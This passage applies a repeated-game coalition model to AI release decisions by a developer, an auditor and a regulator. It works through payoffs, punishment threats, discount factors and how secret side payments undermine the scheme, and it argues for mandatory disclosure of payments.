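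Their scheme also works for the deployment example with an empty core. In that example, the developer and the auditor can force full release (r), the developer and the regulator can force limited release (l), and the auditor and the regulator can force a hold (h). Suppose they decide about a new model every month and value the outcomes as follows:

| Party | r | l | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2 | 3 | 1 |
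| Auditor | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Regulator | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose they plan to release every model fully. The developer and the regulator would both gain this month by switching to limited release. The plan therefore specifies that, if they do, the parties will hold every later model. The developer would then get 3 once and 1 every month afterwards, instead of 2 every month. If δ is the weight it gives to next month relative to this one, switching doesn't pay as long as

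3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2,

which means that δ must be at least 1/2. The regulator would still like to switch, but it can't force a limited release without the developer.

The threat to hold every later model must also be credible. If the developer and the auditor release a model during the holds, the parties switch permanently to limited release, the auditor's worst outcome. If the auditor and the regulator then break that arrangement, the parties return to full release, the regulator's worst outcome. Each punishment falls on one member of the pair, which keeps the pair from forming. Ali and Liu find that a coalition can withstand such punishments only if its members' interests are closely aligned.

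The scheme works only if there are later decisions. If the developer thinks this month's model is more likely than not to be the last one that matters, its δ is below 1/2 and the threat fails. A state that expects to win an AI race outright is in a similar position.

Secret payments can also defeat the scheme. In the example, the developer and the regulator together get 3 a month from full release. If they switch, they get 5 in the first month and 4 in every later one. The regulator could therefore share its gains with the developer so that both do better. If a payment would be too obvious a bribe, the regulator could relax some other rule instead.

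If everyone can see the payments, the plan can make the punishment depend on who paid whom, which divides the pair again. Ali and Liu find the same pattern in a model of repeated hiring. Workers or firms can sustain a wide range of wages by punishing those who deviate when past wages are public, but if only the employer and the employee know the wage, the only possible outcomes are those in the core of a single round.

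They also consider repeated negotiations in which some players have vetoes. In a single negotiation, the core gives the veto players everything. Repetition can support a more equal division, but secret payments make that division unstable. An agreement that relies on future punishment should therefore require the parties to disclose what they pay one another, including for any other work the auditor does for the developer.
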